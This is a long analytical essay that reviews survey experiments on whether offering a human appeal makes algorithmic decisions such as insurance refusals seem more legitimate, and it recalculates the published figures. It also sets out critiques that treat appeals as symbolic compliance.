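|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1 to 5 | +1.44 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 1 to 5 | +0.83 |
| Trust in the system | 1 to 5 | +0.65 |
| Acceptance | 1 to 5 | +0.69 |
| Intention to use the system | 1 to 7 | +0.86 |

The effect on the perceived fairness of the procedure is the most telling of these. Winners rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer than losers did, although both had read the same kinds of explanation. The Swedish researchers described the same influence of outcomes on how people judge a procedure, and it could affect appeals too. A policyholder who has just lost may assume that even a good review board exists to wear her down.

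The explanations made no detectable difference. Esch and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. A factor below 1 favours the model without an effect. For every rating, the factor for the explanations was 0.003 or lower, which favours no effect by more than 300 to one. The researchers had expected explanations to matter more to people who lost, but they found strong evidence against that too. Bayes factors depend partly on how large an effect researchers assume is plausible before they see the data, and very broad assumptions favour finding no effect. Esch and colleagues kept their software's default assumptions, so factors this close to zero deserve some caution.

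The losses in this experiment were mild. A participant who missed her preferred garden plot was assigned a different one, and she knew she wouldn't actually receive either. All participants had stated their preferences in advance, so the experiment did not compare people who had a say with people who had none. The researchers point out that they tested explanations of how the system decided, rather than why it reached a particular result, and that they did not test voice or the opportunity to correct a decision.

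Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, avoid some of these problems by studying real allocations. In 39 courses at a German university, lecturers used an online tool to assign topics for presentations and projects. They told some classes that an AI would assign the topics and others that the lecturer would. The same simple algorithm assigned the topics in every class, but in the "human" classes the lecturer paused for two or three minutes to make the story believable. Some classes also heard that the process was fair.

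Neither message noticeably changed fairness ratings, which averaged between 3.66 and 3.79 on a five-point scale in all four groups. The Bayes factor was 0.19 for both the supposed decision maker and the assurance of fairness, meaning the data were about five times as likely if the message had no effect. The assurance also did not help students with worse results more than others. But students who considered their own topic favourable gave much higher ratings for fairness, trust and satisfaction.

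This last result is weaker evidence than the paper's subtitle implies by saying that the outcome's favourability "determines" how students see the allocation. The researchers did not randomise who got a good topic, and the 329 students rated how favourable their result was after receiving it, so those who felt well treated may have rated their topics more favourably. The comparison between lecturer and AI doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned whole courses to each version. It suggests that a human name on a decision doesn't necessarily win acceptance, at least when the decision is about a seminar topic. But an assurance of fairness is a minimal form of procedure, because it gives a student who dislikes her topic no recourse.

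### Accuracy and cost

People might also accept a system because it works well, whoever runs it. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, a conjoint experiment in which British residents chose between pairs of systems for processing permits. All respondents considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits that left officials little discretion, and half considered need-based parking permits, which left officials a lot. The table shows how many percentage points each change to a system added to or subtracted from the probability that respondents chose it.

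| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| £1,000 per application instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
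| No appeal instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Accuracy and cost clearly mattered more than human involvement. The 3-point effect for parking permits is uncertain, and the 1-point effect is indistinguishable from zero. Horvath and colleagues found little sign that a larger human role made people more tolerant of inaccurate or expensive systems, though they had expected it to. They suggest that citizens may judge legitimacy more by whether a system makes correct decisions at a reasonable price.

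The ranking depends partly on the options the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts errors from one decision in five to one in a hundred, and cost varied a hundredfold, from £10 to £1,000. Smaller differences in accuracy or cost would have produced smaller effects. But the choice of options probably doesn't explain the whole gap between these effects and that of human involvement, because the gap is wide and officials' share of the decision also varied widely, from nothing to three quarters.

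### The procedural reply

Defenders of procedure can point to the last row of that table, where removing the appeal reduced support by 9 to 12 points. That is more than support gained from raising accuracy from 80% to 90% or from any change in officials' share of the decision. For parking permits with much discretion, it mattered about as much as the move from 80% to 99% accuracy. The effect isn't just a product of the forced choice, because it also appears in the fairness ratings that Horvath and colleagues collected separately. Losing the appeal lowered those ratings about as much as lower accuracy did for parking permits, and about half as much for visas. Respondents read only that an appeal was possible, not whether a human would hear it.

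None of the other experiments on algorithms offered an appeal. They varied explanations, assurances, labels and accounts of how an organisation had built its system, none of which lets a person do anything about a decision she thinks is wrong. Their weak results are evidence against the broad claim that any sign of good procedure makes people accept a decision, but much weaker evidence against the specific claim that people who lose want the decision reviewed.

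The procedural effect can also be substantial when the outcome effect is large. In the second version of the invented insurance survey, a refusal lowered the score by 40 points, and an appeal restored half of them. An insurer can't pay every claim, and once it has refused one, a fair procedure may be all it can still offer. Comparing the sizes of the average effects therefore can't settle the argument.

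Procedural theory doesn't yet explain why the extra benefit for losers that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reported did not appear when Wang, Harper and Zhu varied staff review, or when the two German teams varied explanations and assurances. These features may have been too weak, or the losses too small. People may also react differently to an algorithm's procedures than to a supervisor's or a judge's.

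The permit experiment can't show whether losers value an appeal more, because respondents chose between systems without learning whether anyone had won or lost. Most were also choosing visa rules that would apply to other people. Their support for an appeal may reflect sympathy for applicants, a wish to keep the option for themselves, or the belief that a system that is wrong one time in five needs a way to correct its mistakes. Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that human involvement changed the value of an appeal, but they did not examine whether people wanted an appeal more when the system made more mistakes.

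## The case that an appeal can win acceptance a system has not earned

The participants in the dispute so far disagree about how much an appeal can increase acceptance, but they all treat greater acceptance as a benefit. Critics of procedural safeguards are willing to suppose that an appeal raises ratings, but they doubt that it should. If the insurer's program refuses many valid claims, a policyholder who reads about the review board may find her refusal more acceptable even though the program works as it did before. The critics worry that such acceptance among thousands of customers relieves the insurer of pressure to fix the program.

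### Grievance procedures as symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory behind this worry by studying American workplaces. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) examined why employers had begun to offer non-union employees formal grievance procedures for challenging managers' decisions. The civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and grievance procedures spread in response. Large employers and those close to government felt this pressure most. This is consistent with employers wanting to look lawful, but large employers also have more disputes to settle.

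*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) summarises the theory that grew out of this work, legal endogeneity, which holds that organisations help shape the law that is supposed to regulate them. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers filled the gap with equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. As these became common, lawyers and then judges began to treat their presence as a sign of compliance, even though none of the statutes explicitly required them.

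Symbolic compliance means adopting visible structures that signal respect for the law while changing little in everyday practice. For example, an employer might open an equal opportunity office but give it no power over managers. Grievance procedures make good symbols because they look like courts. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), Edelman and two co-authors called these procedures a "rational myth", a story about the right solution that borrows its form from public law. They argued that courts then recognise and reward structures that resemble their own.

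*When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, analysed a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Over time, judges increasingly treated an employer's structures as evidence that it had not discriminated, without examining whether those structures were adequate. Using the same opinions, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges made this inference. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

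These results don't prove that employers won because of their procedures. A judge who already thinks the employer should win may cite its grievance procedure to support the ruling. The opinions also show how judges react, while the insurance survey is about ordinary people. Still, if professionals with a full case file can mistake the existence of a procedure for evidence that it works, a policyholder with a one-page letter probably can too. Krieger and colleagues suggest that even employees who want to enforce their rights may take such structures as proof of compliance, or expect them to make a legal challenge too difficult.

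### From workplaces to algorithms

Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to algorithms in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019), before he and Martin published their survey. He reviewed proposals to regulate algorithms through explanations, impact assessments, published code and "a human in the loop who can hear someone's appeal". He argued that all of them would fail because companies adopt algorithms largely to save money, and managers with that aim also design the safeguards. A company can keep an impact assessment on file as a defense against people who say its program harmed them, and a human reviewer has only as much power as the company gives them.

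Waldman also thinks that procedures distract from larger questions. He borrows an argument from the legal scholar Paul Butler about *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 Supreme Court ruling that requires states to provide lawyers for poor defendants. Butler argued that the right to a lawyer makes criminal justice look impartial and discourages people from asking why the system imprisons so many of the poor. An insurance appeal could similarly keep the policyholder and the board arguing about her file, so that nobody asks why the insurer predicts which customers are likely to fight.

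Waldman accepts that providing lawyers may be a good idea in itself, and few people would try to help poor defendants by taking their lawyers away. By the same reasoning, an appeal may be worth having even if lawmakers are wrong to do nothing more. Waldman argues from what happened in employment and privacy law, and offers no evidence that appeals are the reason lawmakers do nothing more about algorithmic decisions.

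Waldman would have independent experts test the programs themselves and would ban those that fail. He cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Without waiting for anyone to complain, they found that the systems made the most mistakes about darker-skinned women and the fewest about lighter-skinned men. But Waldman's own theory casts some doubt on his remedy, because he would require technology companies to hire the independent auditors, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor might turn the audit into another symbol.

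### Reviewers who don't catch the mistakes

Green (2022) makes a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. These policies rely on people to recognize when the algorithm is wrong, but the research he reviews suggests that people often can't. They tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often pick the wrong cases.

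Green argues that human oversight does harm when it doesn't work. A legislature might hesitate to let a program decide who receives a benefit, but agree once an official has the final say. If the official rarely catches the program's errors, the legislature has approved a flawed system because of a protection that doesn't work. The agency and the company that sold the program can also blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that any human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

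Policymakers have not generally followed this advice. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI.

Green wrote mainly about officials who supervise an algorithm as it makes decisions, so his evidence applies only partly to appeals. A reviewer who hears an appeal knows that someone disputes the result, and may have documents the program never considered. Both are reasons to expect better corrections. But the reviewer may see the program's answer first and may have little time to question it. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

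Green also uses "legitimise" in a slightly different sense. He is concerned that oversight makes governments willing to adopt faulty algorithms, and he did not measure how the people affected rate the decisions. Those people may be harder to reassure. When Wang, Harper and Zhu told workers that staff reviewed an algorithm's decisions case by case, fairness ratings barely changed. An appeal might reassure both governments and the people affected, which would make it more useful to a company with a faulty algorithm.

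### The burden on the person who was refused

Green's other objection applies directly to appeals. Review on request puts the burden of correction on people the algorithm has already harmed. The policyholder has to suspect a mistake, find out how to appeal, gather evidence and wait for an answer while she is short of the money. The insurer, which has the program and everyone's records, can wait to see who complains.

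This matters more with a program than with an employee because one coding error can affect everyone whose case the program decides. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, pointed out that administrative law traditionally has separate procedures for making rules, which the public can comment on, and for deciding individual cases, in which a person can have a hearing. Automated systems combine the two, because a programmer who translates a policy into code may change the rule for everyone without a public process. One of Citron's examples is Colorado's benefits system, which issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare after its launch in 2004. A hearing can correct one of those decisions without changing the code that produced it.

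People can rate an appeal process highly even when it corrects few of a system's errors. In a hypothetical case, an insurer's program wrongly refuses claims from 1,000 people, and every refusal letter offers an appeal to a human review board. Fifty people appeal and 40 win. The board corrects 80% of the cases it hears, but 960 of the 1,000 people still don't get the money the insurer owes them, because 950 never appeal and 10 lose. If each claim is worth $2,000, the insurer pays out $80,000 and keeps $1.92 million.

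In Martin and Waldman's survey, stories with a bad outcome received an average rating of −4.07 when they mentioned no safeguard and 17.89 when they mentioned an appeal, a rise of about 22 points. Suppose the offer of an appeal raises acceptance by the same amount for all 1,000 people who receive letters. This is a large assumption, because the survey respondents were reading about strangers. The offer then adds 1,000 × 22 = 22,000 points of acceptance in total. The 40 people who win their appeals account for 40 × 22 = 880 of those points. The other 21,120, or 96%, come from people whose outcomes did not change.

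| Group | People | Rise in acceptance, in points | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and won | 40 | 880 | 40 |
| Appealed and lost | 10 | 220 | 0 |
| Did not appeal | 950 | 20,900 | 0 |

These ratings measure people's reactions to the letter, before the board has heard any appeals. They would be the same whether the board later reversed all 50 refusals or none, because Martin and Waldman's respondents never learned how an appeal turned out. Neither the insurer nor a regulator can therefore use the rise in ratings to judge whether the board corrects mistakes.

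Whether the offer harmed the 960 depends on what would have happened without it. If they had stayed angry, some might have complained to a regulator or hired a lawyer, and the insurer might have had to fix the program and pay everyone. In that case the appeal cost them money by calming them down. If they would have given up anyway, the appeal helped 40 people and left the rest no worse off. None of these critics measured which outcome is more common, so their argument is stronger as a warning against relying on ratings than as a reason to abolish appeals.

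### How appeals can expose a faulty system

Defenders of appeals can reply that 40 reversals out of 50 are a sign that the program is faulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the board records its reasons and finds that the program made 36 of the 40 wrongful refusals because it treats scanned receipts as missing. The insurer can then search its records for other claims with scanned receipts. If it finds and pays 860 more that were wrongly refused, the 50 appeals will have led to 900 corrections instead of 40. Abiri has this in mind when he calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules".

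This requires much more than a review board. The board has to record why it reversed each decision, in a form that lets staff compare cases. Someone with authority over the program has to receive those records and be required to act on them. The insurer then has to reopen earlier refusals that share the fault, without waiting for those customers to appeal. Someone outside the company must be able to check that all this happened, because an insurer that finds 860 more mistakes owes another $1.72 million. Research on workplaces supports this last condition. Krieger and colleagues note that many common diversity programmes achieved little, while agreements that held employers accountable for concrete targets increased the number of women and minorities in management.

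Even a careful insurer will miss some faults this way. If a fault affects only 20 people and each has a 5% chance of appealing, the probability that none of them appeals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a group whose members appeal only 1% of the time, perhaps because the forms are not in their language, that probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If only one person appeals, the insurer may also treat the error as an isolated mistake. The insurer would need to recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals, which is close to the quality control that Citron recommends for automated systems.

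Abiri adds a problem that better appeals can't solve. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms and publishes reasoned opinions. In his view, such a body can make a company's moderation of speech more legitimate, but it can't justify a private company having so much power over public speech. The policyholder could likewise have an excellent hearing and still object that an insurer should never use a prediction of how hard she will fight.

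### Limits on inputs and uses

Martin and Waldman reach a similar conclusion about policy. They say they are not suggesting that a safeguard makes algorithmic decisions legitimate. They urge policymakers to consider limits on what information algorithms may use and what organisations may use them for, rather than procedural safeguards. They also advise American lawmakers to be careful about copying the GDPR's procedural approach.

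They base this preference on two findings. Decisions received low ratings when the program used race or the day of the week, and an appeal did not make up for the use of race. Unlike an appeal, a ban on an input also protects people who would never have complained. In the invented example, a rule that stopped the insurer from using an improper factor could have protected everyone it refused on that ground, whether or not they knew about it.

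The survey supports this conclusion less directly than it supports the finding about race. None of the stories described a company that had stopped using a factor or a law that prohibited one, and Martin and Waldman acknowledge that they only infer that dropping a discriminatory algorithm might raise legitimacy. Their disclaimer also applies to their own proposal. Low ratings alone can't show that lawmakers should ban an input, just as high ratings can't show that an appeal makes a system legitimate. The case for banning race as an input has to rest on discrimination being wrong, which it would be even if respondents had approved of it.

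Limits on inputs would also fail to prevent some errors. A ban on improper factors would not have helped Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the wrong debt-to-income ratio in her file, because lenders have good reason to use that ratio. She would still have needed someone to correct it.

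## How much of a bad outcome an appeal offsets

Aisha would need an appeal even if offering one did nothing for her bank's reputation. But people who welcome appeals because they increase acceptance, and people who distrust them for the same reason, both assume that offering one noticeably raises perceived legitimacy. Martin and Waldman's averages suggest that it does. In their surveys, an appeal offset more than half of the loss in perceived legitimacy from a bad outcome. That figure compares two surveys with different respondents, however, and a comparison within a single survey gives a smaller one. When the program had used race, the appeal made little or no difference.

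### What the respondents read

In the survey that tested appeals after good and bad outcomes, a story about a refused insurance claim looked like this:

A computer program decides which insurance claims to pay based on how likely the policyholder is to fight a denial. A policyholder is told that the program has denied their claim and that automated decisions can be appealed to a review board.

Respondents rated each story from −100 to +100. Some surveys also gave a basis for the decision, such as race or the day of the week, in a sentence just before the safeguard.

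In four of the nine surveys, the stories mentioned no safeguard. One survey gave only the decision, one added the outcome, one added the ground, and one added both. Four more surveys repeated these combinations with one of the five safeguards in every story. In the ninth, a human made the decision, and the stories gave an outcome and a ground but no safeguard.

Between 384 and 538 people in the United States took each survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each person was paid $1.60 to $1.80. Martin and Waldman admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. The published totals imply 25 stories per person in six surveys and 30 in the other three.

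They also removed people who seemed to have clicked through without judging the stories, partly by looking for ratings clustered around −100, 0 or +100. This probably improved the data, but it may also have excluded people who sincerely believe that no program should make such decisions, because they might drag the slider to the far left every time. Without them, the sample would react more to details like an appeal than the public does.

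Martin and Waldman test whether relationships hold, such as whether an appeal makes a decision seem more legitimate after a bad outcome. Their sample can support conclusions of that kind, though they don't claim that it represents Americans in general. It gives much less reason to expect that an appeal would raise ratings by the same number of points among an insurer's actual customers.

### How far an appeal narrows the gap

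The main result consists of four averages.

| | No safeguard | Appeal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 | 2.60 |
| Bad outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 | 21.96 |
| Gap between good and bad | 37.30 | 17.94 | |

Without a safeguard, decisions with bad outcomes were rated 37.30 points lower than decisions with good outcomes. With an appeal, the gap shrank by 19.36 points, or 52%, to 17.94. Ratings of bad outcomes rose by 21.96 points, or 59% of the original gap, but the gap shrank by less because ratings of good outcomes also rose a little. Bad outcomes with an appeal were still rated 15.34 points lower on average than good outcomes without one.

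The appeal also moved the average for bad outcomes from just below zero to clearly above it. Martin and Waldman report only averages, so we can't tell whether most respondents went from disagreeing to agreeing. The average could have risen by 22 points because everyone moved the slider a little or because a minority moved it a long way.

The researchers treat the 2.60-point rise for good outcomes as no effect, although the test was borderline (t = 1.74). The appeal therefore helped almost only when the outcome was bad, as procedural theory predicts. But the same pattern would appear if people valued an appeal only as a chance at a better result. A policyholder whose claim was paid in full has nothing to appeal, so the sentence about the review board is useless to her. A sharper test of procedural theory would use a procedure that can benefit both winners and losers, such as a hearing before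 the decision.

### Separating the appeal from the change of survey

The two columns of averages come from different surveys, because no survey included both stories with an appeal and stories with no safeguard. Martin and Waldman don't name the surveys, but the averages can easily be matched to them. The midpoint of 33.23 and −4.07 is 14.58, close to the overall average of 14.14 in the survey with outcomes and no safeguards. The averages for appeals fit the survey with outcomes and safeguards. The only other survey with both also included grounds such as race, and its ratings were far lower.

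The 22-point rise therefore combines the effect of the appeal with the effects of every other difference between the surveys. For example, 49.4% of respondents were over 35 in the survey without safeguards, compared with 59.0% in the survey with them. The surveys also differed in length, with 25 stories in one and 30 in the other. Reading repeatedly about audits and appeals may change how respondents judge all the stories.

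A comparison within the survey that had safeguards avoids these problems. In that survey, an appeal raised ratings by 8.33 points compared with notice, and a bad outcome lowered them by 27.43. The 8.33 is an average over good and bad outcomes, so if an appeal did little for ratings of good outcomes, it raised ratings of bad ones by more than that. Martin and Waldman's article doesn't report the effect on bad outcomes alone within this survey, but its published numbers are enough for a rough estimate.

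Let *b* be the gain from an appeal after a bad outcome and *g* the gain after a good one, both compared with notice. Good and bad outcomes were about equally common, so:

(b + g) / 2 = 8.33

The difference between *b* and *g* is the amount by which an appeal narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes. With an appeal, the gap was 17.94. Across all five safeguards it averaged 27.43, so for the other four it must have averaged:

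(5 × 27.43 − 17.94) / 4 = 29.80

An appeal raised ratings by 8.33 points on average, and it narrowed the gap between good and bad outcomes by 29.80 − 17.94 = 11.86 points. Its estimated effect was therefore about 14 points for a bad outcome (8.33 plus half of 11.86) and about 2 points for a good one (8.33 minus half of 11.86).

The estimate assumes that notice leaves about the same gap as the other safeguards and that the regression results hold for all five business decisions. The second assumption is doubtful because the regressions compare hiring and insurance with ads and music, and appear to leave out the stories about removed videos. In the survey without safeguards, the drop from a bad outcome is 43.90 points in the regression but 37.30 in the averages for all five decisions. If the regression overstates the drop by the same proportion in the survey with safeguards, the gain for bad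 outcomes falls to about 12 points.

An appeal would then offset 12 to 14 points of a bad outcome's effect instead of 22. The difference is smaller as a share of that effect, because a bad outcome also had less effect in this survey. Fourteen points is 48% of the 29.80-point gap under the other safeguards, compared with the 59% implied by the original averages.

Notice itself may account for the missing 8 to 10 points. By this estimate, bad outcomes with notice averaged roughly 4 to 6, compared with −4.07 when the story mentioned no safeguard. Perhaps a refused policyholder seems better treated when the insurer tells her anything at all about how it decided. If so, an appeal would add 22 points compared with silence and 12 to 14 compared with notice. The difference could also come from the change of respondents, and the two explanations can't be separated using these surveys.

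The other surveys are a reason for caution about such comparisons. Each row of the next table compares the average ratings in a survey without safeguards and the matching survey with them. The last column gives the effect of an appeal compared with notice, using only the survey with safeguards.

| Stories give the decision and | Average, no safeguards | Average, with safeguards | Change | Appeal compared with notice |
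|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 25.53 | 18.58 | −6.95 | +4.54 |
| the outcome | 14.14 | 19.26 | +5.12 | +8.33 |
| a ground | −14.05 | −11.38 | +2.67 | +1.10 |
| the outcome and a ground | −20.65 | −9.84 | +10.81 | +1.65 |

Adding safeguards to the stories lowered the average by 7 points in one pair of surveys and raised it by 11 in another. Some of this difference may reflect how safeguards work in different situations, but some may reflect who took each survey and when. Those differences between surveys could explain a rise of 10 points, but a rise of 22 is too large to dismiss that way.

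The top row also qualifies one of Martin and Waldman's conclusions. When the stories gave neither an outcome nor a ground, those with an appeal scored 4.54 points higher than those with notice, which they describe as a legitimacy dividend. But the stories with an appeal averaged about 25.4 (calculated from the same regression), compared with 25.53 for stories without any safeguard. Readers who didn't know the outcome seem to have given the organisation no extra credit for offering an appeal, and to have marked it down for some of the other safeguards.

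The effect of an appeal is statistically indistinguishable from zero in the bottom two rows, which show the surveys where some programs relied on race or the day of the week.

### When the program uses race or the day of the week

The grounds for a decision affected ratings more than its outcome did. In the survey that specified both but mentioned no safeguard, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 15.19 points. Using the day of the week lowered it by 32.22 points compared with using online activity, and using race lowered it by 42.39. All these ratings came from a single group of respondents, so the comparison doesn't depend on matching different surveys.

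Decisions based partly on race seemed illegitimate even when the outcome was good, averaging −34.18, compared with −43.59 when it was bad. An insurer that used race and paid a claim in full would therefore look far less legitimate than one that refused a claim in a story with no mention of race, where bad outcomes averaged −4.07. These averages come from different surveys, but the 30-point difference is much larger than the shifts in the previous table.

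Martin and Waldman also tested whether an appeal could make up for deciding on bad grounds. As they had for outcomes, they compared surveys with and without safeguards.

| Stories | No safeguard | Appeal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week, no outcome given | −21.87 | −13.12 | 8.75 |
| Race, no outcome given | −34.09 | −31.94 | 2.15 |
| Race, good outcome | −34.18 | −24.59 | 9.59 |
| Race, bad outcome | −43.59 | −33.17 | 10.42 |

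The 2.15-point rise for race was not statistically significant, but the other three rises were. The paper concludes that an appeal helps modestly when a program uses an arbitrary factor like the day of the week, but not when it uses an unjust one like race. It describes the gains for race in the last two rows as slight.

Even these gains may owe little to the appeal. In the survey with grounds and safeguards but no outcomes, the average rating was −11.38. Each ground appeared in about a third of the stories, and the regression puts the day of the week 27.29 points below online activity and race 43.69 points below it. If *a* is the average for online activity, then:

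−11.38 = a − (27.29 + 43.69) / 3

This gives *a* = 12.28, so across all safeguards, stories in which the program used the day of the week averaged about −15.0 and stories in which it used race averaged about −31.4. Stories with an appeal averaged −13.12 and −31.94, which is about 2 points higher than the typical safeguard for the day of the week and no higher for race. Most of the 8.75-point rise in the table seems to come from the change of survey.

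For the stories that gave both outcome and ground, the same calculation gives an average for race of about −28.6 across all five safeguards, compared with −28.9 for the stories about race with an appeal. The gains of about 10 points in the table are also close to the general rise in ratings of 10.81 points between the two surveys. Good outcomes gained almost as much as bad ones, which is odd if the appeal caused the gains, because a satisfied person has no reason to appeal.

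The appeal may have done so little here for at least two reasons. Respondents may have thought that a review board can correct a mistake in one person's file but can't excuse a company for using race. They may also have thought that the board might apply the company's own rules and uphold the decision, since nothing in the story suggests that it would reject race as a ground. This second explanation is close to Martin and Waldman's reading.

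Alternatively, the references to race may have drawn attention away from the safeguards, as Martin and Waldman had feared. A respondent who reads about race in every third story may stop paying attention to review boards in all of them. One could check this by measuring how much an appeal helped in the same surveys when the program used only online activity. If it still helped, race was the obstacle. Otherwise, respondents had probably stopped noticing appeals. Their article doesn't report this comparison.

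The wording may also have made the grounds seem worse. Respondents learned about all of them, even online activity, in a sentence that began "It turns out", as if someone had uncovered a secret. The sentence also didn't say whether race had helped or harmed the person. Respondents might assume that a hired applicant's race had helped her, and object for a different reason than if it had harmed her. And if they took "legitimate" to mean "lawful", some of the penalty for race reflects their beliefs about discrimination law. The finding about race still matters, but these problems make the size of the penalty harder to interpret.

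### Playlists and insurance claims

The main result is an average over five business decisions, some of which matter little. Martin and Waldman give separate averages for pivotal decisions (hiring and insurance) and less important ones (ads and music), but only for stories without safeguards. The first column below comes from the survey whose stories gave only the decision.

| | No outcome given | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Gap between good and bad |
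|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads and music | 51.35 | 50.21 | −9.31 | 59.52 |
| Hiring and insurance | 4.15 | 23.19 | −3.49 | 26.68 |

The outcome mattered more than twice as much for ads and music. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get simple decisions right, so they are unpleasantly surprised by a playlist full of songs they dislike.

The paper's discussion section seems to contradict these averages. It says that good outcomes increase the legitimacy of important decisions but not of unimportant ones, even though a good playlist scored almost 60 points higher than a bad one. The claim would make sense if it compares good outcomes with stories that gave no outcome, though the paper doesn't say this. On that comparison, a good outcome adds nothing for ads and music (51.35 with no outcome, 50.21 with a good one) but adds 19 points for hiring and insurance (4.15 and 23.19).

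Readers may have filled in the missing outcomes themselves. When a story about ads or music gave no outcome, they rated it as if the outcome had been good. When a story about hiring or insurance gave none, their average rating was less than a third of the way from the rating for a bad outcome to the rating for a good one. If people already expect an insurer's program to refuse claims, a refusal will lower its perceived legitimacy only a little, and a payment will raise it. This would also explain why the penalty for pivotal decisions was 47.20 points when the stories gave no outcome and 10.62 when they did.

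Martin and Waldman didn't publish the effect of an appeal for each kind of decision, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point rise applies to insurance. A bad outcome lowered the legitimacy of pivotal decisions by 26.68 points. If an appeal added 22 points to those decisions, it would make up for most of the loss. If the 22 points were an average raised by much larger gains for ads and playlists, an appeal might do much less for a refused claim. That sounds implausible, since few listeners would appeal a bad song choice, but decisions about ads and music also had more legitimacy to regain. The conclusion that an appeal offsets about half of a bad outcome therefore describes a mixture of decisions, only a fifth of which concerned insurance.

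### How much legitimacy a program lacks to begin with

People often describe an appeal to a human as restoring something that automation has taken away. If so, decisions by humans should seem clearly more legitimate than the same decisions by programs. Two of Martin and Waldman's surveys can be compared to test this, because they used the same outcomes and grounds but differed in who decided.

| | Human decides | Program decides |
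|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −17.11 | −20.65 |
| Effect of a pivotal decision | −25.68 | −23.30 |
| Effect of a bad outcome | −12.92 | −15.19 |
| Effect of using the day of the week | −31.28 | −32.22 |
| Effect of using race | −40.26 | −42.39 |

The human decisions averaged only 3.54 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents reacted to each feature in almost the same way, objecting to a person who used race about as strongly as to a program that did. The surveys again had different respondents, although the two groups were similar in age and sex.

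The difference between humans and programs is no larger in the stories where the decision used only online activity. By the same kind of calculation as before, those stories averaged about 6.7 for humans and 4.2 for programs. So the low averages probably don't explain why the difference is small, even though two thirds of the stories involved race or the day of the week and respondents may have disliked those too much to care who decided.

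Waldman and Martin found less consistent results for government decisions, such as who gets parole and which potholes a city repairs. Decisions by humans averaged −8.72. Programs averaged −3.86, slightly better than humans, when the agency told citizens about them, and −26.39 when it did not. The stories in that last group explicitly described an organisation that neither notified citizens nor oversaw the decision. Saying that safeguards are missing probably sounds worse than not mentioning them, so the 18-point gap with humans may reflect secrecy and neglect more than automation.

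Other experiments also suggest that automating a decision doesn't reduce its perceived fairness by a fixed amount. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, participants rated decisions about equally fair whether an algorithm or a human made them, although this varied between scenarios. In both cases, they rated decisions with successful outcomes as fairer than those with unsuccessful ones. *For Me or Against Me?* notes that people judged AI to be fairer in some earlier studies and humans to be fairer in others. It argues that how fair people think an AI is depends on the situation, including whether the decision goes in their favour.

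In the business surveys, then, automation itself did little damage for an appeal to repair. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 15.19 points when a program decided and 12.92 when a human did, so most of the drop after a refusal would remain if the insurer replaced its program with an employee. An appeal against the employee's refusal would probably raise ratings too. Martin and Waldman didn't offer an appeal in any of the stories with a human decision maker, so their study can't show whether appeals help algorithms more than they help humans.

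### Someone else's refusal

The respondents judged what happened to a stranger, which is the right perspective for some purposes. *Humans versus machines*, a vignette survey about automated decisions, deliberately avoided casting its respondents as the decider or the person affected, in order to measure what citizens thought of the systems themselves. An insurer worried about its public reputation, or a legislature deciding whether to require appeals, might want the same information.

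It is less useful for predicting how the policyholder will react. She has lost money, and in the Mechanical Turk experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu, people who believed they had failed rated the process much less fair. Her anger might reduce the effect of an appeal. But she might also value the appeal more than a survey respondent would, because she can actually use it. The ratings don't show which effect is stronger.

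Respondents also had to guess how the review board worked. Some may have imagined a careful panel that often sides with customers, and others a formality. The 22 points are an average across these guesses. A company known for rejecting every appeal might get a much smaller effect, and one that publishes a high rate of reversals might get a larger one.

Martin and Waldman treat the appeal to a board as an appeal to a human, which is reasonable because most people probably picture a board as a group of people. But every story with an appeal described it in the same words, and none had a program hear the appeal, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the benefit came from the humans rather than from the chance to have the decision reconsidered.

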